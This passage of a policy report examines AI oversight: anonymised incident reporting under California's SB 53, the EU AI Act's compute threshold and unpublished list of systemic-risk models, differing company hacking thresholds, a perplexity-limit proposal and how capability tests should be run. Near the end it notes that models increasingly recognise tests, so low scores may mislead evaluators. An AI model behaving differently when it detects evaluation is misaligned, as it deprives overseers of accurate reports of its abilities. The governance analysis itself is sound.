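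Withholding names may not keep a developer anonymous. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including ones from OpenAI and xAI. Suppose the law covers five developers and the 2027 summary mentions one serious incident. The four that had no incident would have good reason to say so, and their denials would be fairly credible because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The fifth developer's silence would then identify it. If the other four also stayed silent, customers might suspect all five, which would harm the four that had no incident.

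Cal OES could reduce this risk by combining several years of reports or describing incidents vaguely, but either would make the summary less useful. NASA can remove an airline's name and still describe what happened in detail because, with thousands of flights a day, the airline is hard to identify.

### Naming later, or only those who conceal

The state could publish names after a delay, as the US Federal Reserve does with banks that borrow from its emergency lending window. Banks fear that borrowing will make them look weak, so since 2010 the law has required the Fed to name them about two years later. Two years would be too long for AI users, because developers often replace a model within months, but researchers could still check the old reports. A delay of about three months would be more useful to customers but would deter more developers from reporting. In the example, if a three-month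 delay halved the cost of being named to $25 million, reporting would still cost far more than staying silent.

Waiting to name a model until its developer has fixed the problem would follow the practice of coordinated disclosure for software flaws. This approach rewards quick repairs and avoids publicizing a weakness that attackers can still use. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise the slowest developer would stay anonymous longest. Open-weight models would have to be an exception, since their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

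A third possibility is to protect developers that report incidents promptly and name those that conceal them. Similarly, the first cartel member to confess to US competition authorities can escape prosecution, and the authorities keep its identity confidential while they pursue the others. After the Justice Department made this protection more certain in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will confess first. An AI developer has no such partner, so the threat of exposure would have to come from its employees, outside auditors or the victims of an attack.

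Conditional naming fits the example best, because developers would lose little by reporting an incident and much more by concealing it. The state would have to count a deliberate failure to investigate as concealment, or developers would choose not to investigate. It should also stop withholding the developer's name once people have been hurt, as aviation does, and tell customers directly if they need to stop using a model. The developer may be less willing to report next time in those cases, but a company whose servers are under attack needs the warning before the annual summary is published.

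## The European AI Act: a threshold that leads to a public list of models

The European Union's AI Act defines a class of especially powerful models and requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish a list of them. The EU would therefore name models before anything goes wrong, whereas California keeps the names in its incident reports secret. The ESRB left readers to decide for themselves which models had "cyber capability". A list would spare them that work, provided that the Commission publishes it and the rule for inclusion still makes sense.

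### From a class to a name

The Act calls the class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market, either because a model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, so a fault in one hospital's chatbot would not count.

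That definition alone isn't enough to sort models, so the Act also presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission expects developers to estimate this total before a large training run begins. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. By this approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would exceed it, at 1.08 × 10²⁵.

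A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. It can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the classification ends from that day. Until then, the developer must test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Good safeguards are not normally a reason to end the classification, because the Commission considers that they make a model's systemic risk acceptable but do not eliminate it.

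The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include how autonomously the model can act and what tools it can use. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the class or poses a concrete risk at EU level. Alerts go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, rather than to the public. The panel had only recently met for the first time when *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026.

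A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months but must give new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

### The missing list

As a final step, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and must keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no interval for updates.

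No such list appears to have been public by early December 2026. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it described a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a list of organisations that had signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but no list of models. Six weeks later, it would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

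The AI Office probably has a working record of which developers have systemic-risk models. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It would have needed some idea of which developers those were. The record may be incomplete, or some developers may be contesting their classification, and either would be a reason to delay a list. But banks and hospitals can't use the record while it stays inside the AI Office.

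Readers may also find the list hard to interpret when it appears. The Commission counts every version a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever their product names. Under this rule, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would be one model, despite the gap between their hacking scores. The Commission chose the rule for legal certainty, because it is hard to decide which later changes are large enough to create a new model. It acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public.

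Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the same rule, a release from late 2026 can still get that extension if it comes from an old enough training run. Its absence from a list would then be due to the age of its base model.

Developers have already used inconsistent names under another of the Act's disclosure rules, which requires them to publish summaries of their training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, found that Google had published one summary for a "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", while Anthropic and Mistral had written separate ones for models within a family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if Sol shares Luna's base, but AIAL could not tell whether it does. The Act's public list of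 models would have the same problem unless each entry gave all the product names it covered.

Meanwhile, the public has learned some names from news of enforcement. On 10 September, when Euronews published *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. A month later, the Commission demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about model risks, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Readers of these stories would know two developers' names but not which other companies' models had the same legal status.

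### Would a listing be a warning?

A place on the list would be a classification. For a model above the line, it could mean only that the developer had reported a large number and the Commission had not accepted a rebuttal. But "systemic risk" sounds like a finding of danger, and the further a case goes, the more like a warning it becomes:

| Step | What it establishes | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
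| --- | --- | --- |
| Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Training used a lot of computation | Officials tested the model and found it dangerous |
| Successful rebuttal | The model is less capable than the most advanced ones | The model is safe for any purpose |
| Designation by the Commission | Its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models | It has already harmed someone |
| Alert from the scientific panel | Experts suspect a risk, or that the model belongs in the class | The Commission agrees with them |
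| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission considers the action necessary | Every copy is gone |

Bank regulation has a similar label. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, publishes a list of "global systemically important banks" each November. A bank is on it because its failure would damage many others, not because it is likely to fail. Most people in finance understand this, partly because the scoring method is public and the list comes out every year. Buyers of AI have had no practice reading such a list. A developer could also claim, roughly correctly, that its listing proves its model is among the best in the world.

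The Commission can do much more than label a model. It can demand documents, test the model and order the developer to reduce a risk. Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission would normally talk to the developer first and could make the developer's promises binding. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. An order to withdraw a model would have to name it, and users would learn far more from the order than from the list.

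### What three years do to a fixed number

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get more from each operation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that only just reached the threshold takes less computation each year:

| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Share of the original |
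| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁵ | All |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1/6 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1/36 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 1/216 |

By the third year, the model would be below both the systemic-risk threshold and 10²³ operations, the Commission's rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Estimates of efficiency are uncertain and differ between tasks. If the true rate were threefold a year, the same ability would still need only a twenty-seventh of the computation after three years.

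France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Many of these models would be ordinary by then, since a model that led the field in 2023 no longer does.

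The two sides want the threshold to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, while one meant to identify models that can do a certain amount of harm has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The Act's wording fits the first purpose better, because it compares each model with "the most advanced". The second matters more for a warning, because a criminal who can break into a hospital's computer systems with a three-year-old model doesn't need a better one.

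Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some frontier ones, fell below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it may still cover them, but Kaplan did not say how far below 10²⁶ they were.

Models trained on the output of other models can fall below the threshold more easily. When a developer uses another model to generate non-public training data, the Commission counts the computation used to generate the data, but not the computation used to train that other model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 10²⁴ to generate examples from it, and trains a smaller model on them with 4 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, even if it has gained much of the larger model's ability.

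A similar gap exists when someone modifies another company's model. As a rough guide, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the changes used more than a third of the original training computation. Training a model to be better at hacking could take far less. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

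The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and its research service had coordinated six expert reports, one of them on compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed the threshold review as a priority for the year but de-prioritised the criteria for systemic risk. This ranking is questionable, because the Commission needs good criteria to designate capable models that fall below any threshold. In spring, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review", and the July announcement of enforcement gave no new figure.

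### "High" at OpenAI, unrated at Anthropic

A threshold based on what a model can do avoids the problem of efficiency. But developers have written their own, and these can classify similar models differently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three companies use for hacking:

- OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can automate whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A further level, "Critical", covers attacks on well-defended systems without human help.
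- Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- Anthropic had no threshold. An earlier version of its safety policy described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category.

OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after version 3.0, had no comparable rating, although the UK AI Security Institute found the two models about equally good at hacking. Mythos would probably have met OpenAI's definition of High too. The simulated network it took over had no active defenders, so it may not have counted as "reasonably hardened", but Anthropic had announced that the model could find and exploit flaws.

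The company without a threshold was also more cautious about release. The two models were close, but a bank could not have learned this from either the ratings or OSFI's email. It would have worried about GPT-5.5 if it had compared only the ratings, and about Mythos if it had read only the email.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can disagree even if they test the same model, because OpenAI's threshold depends on ability and Google DeepMind's on expected harm. Anterola and colleagues try to convert one kind of threshold into the other. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm from a success (*h*). They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI to find how much AI adds. They also multiply the harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model, which is 1 for public access, lower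 for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would add $2 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through a public service. Suppose also that restricting access would cut this to $200 million, and that releasing the weights openly would triple it to $6 billion. Under a $1 billion limit, the model would pass or fail depending on how its developer released it. That is sensible for a rule about release but awkward for a warning, because a leak could push a model over the limit without changing its abilities.

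Small improvements can also matter more than you would expect from a test score. Many attacks have several stages, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. An attack with four stages and an 80% chance of success at each works 41% of the time. Raising the chance to 90% per stage raises the overall rate to 66%, so attackers would succeed 60% more often.

The weakness of a harm threshold is that nobody can observe the harm directly. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion in global cybercrime damage a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion would be undetectable within that range. They describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose a number.

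Company thresholds are vague more generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, though this was before it dropped the hacking category. Several companies also judged risk relative to competitors, so one company's looser standard could give others an excuse to loosen theirs.

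Developers' own definitions also affect enforcement of the AI Act, because the AI Office reviews safety decisions that rest partly on them. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) proposed a public taxonomy of those decisions, including what a company means by "safe" and when it stops testing. Readers could then see why two ratings differed, though they would still need a common test to learn which model was more dangerous.

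### Could prediction be the yardstick?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives the next three words of a document probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The predictions are then as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity has one clear advantage over computation as a threshold, which is that it measures the result of training rather than the computation used. A developer could not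 get under the limit simply by training more efficiently.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could flatten a model's probabilities so that the right word gets 40% instead of 80% but remains the first choice. The model's perplexity would double from 1.25 to 2.5, but it could still give the same answers.

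An inspector with full access could detect that trick. The inspector would find it harder to object if a developer stopped improving a model's predictions and focused on reinforcement learning, which can make the model better at writing code or hacking without lowering its perplexity. Kaplan warned that a limit would push laboratories in this direction. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would be subject to the limit, but Kaplan's warning is consistent with what Bengio and colleagues found about where improvements come from.

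Companies would also have to agree on the text used to measure perplexity and keep it secret, because a model trained on it will predict it unusually well. OpenAI's published record uses its own code, which outsiders can't see. Even with a secret shared text, nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to take over a company network. A bank therefore could not act on the number, though it might help laboratories pace their research.

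### A test, a tester, a date and a review rule

Before an agency bases a warning on a threshold, it needs to settle what test to use, who runs it, when the result was true and when someone will look again. None of the existing thresholds does all of this:

| Threshold or test | Test | Tester | Date | Review rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act's 10²⁵ operations | Estimate of training computation | Developer, with possible checks by the Commission | Notification within two weeks | Commission adjusts the number "when necessary" |
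| OpenAI's "High" | Company's own evaluations | OpenAI | Usually at release | OpenAI decides |
| Perplexity proposal | Prediction of text not yet agreed | Not settled | Not settled | Limits would evolve |
| UK Institute's simulated attack | Ten attempts at 32 steps | Government institute | 30 April 2026 for GPT-5.5 | No fixed schedule |

The simulated attack is closest to the hazard, but it would need a carefully chosen pass mark. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a rule of "any success" would miss it about one time in three. With 30 attempts, the chance of catching it rises to 96%. At the $5,000–$10,000 per attempt that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for Mythos, 30 attempts would cost $150,000–$300,000. A government could afford that for the few models that matter most.

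The tester should be independent of the developer and have access before release, which the EU did not have with Mythos. It should also keep full logs, as the Japanese testers of GLM-5.3 did. A more serious difficulty, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models have become better at telling tests from real use. A low score may therefore mean that the model recognised the test, so an agency should be slower to clear a model than to warn about one.

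The date has to come with a version, because the Commission's definition of a model can cover several releases with very different abilities. The six months in German law would be too long for the review, because GLM-5.2 remained its developer's newest model for only 28 days after CAISI's report on it. An agency could retest every three months and whenever a developer releases a major update.

The review rule should also cover what happens when many models pass. Raising the mark to keep the list short would remove models that are as dangerous as before. Changing the mark when defences change would make more sense, for instance if most companies had segmented their networks, since segmentation hindered Mythos in tests.
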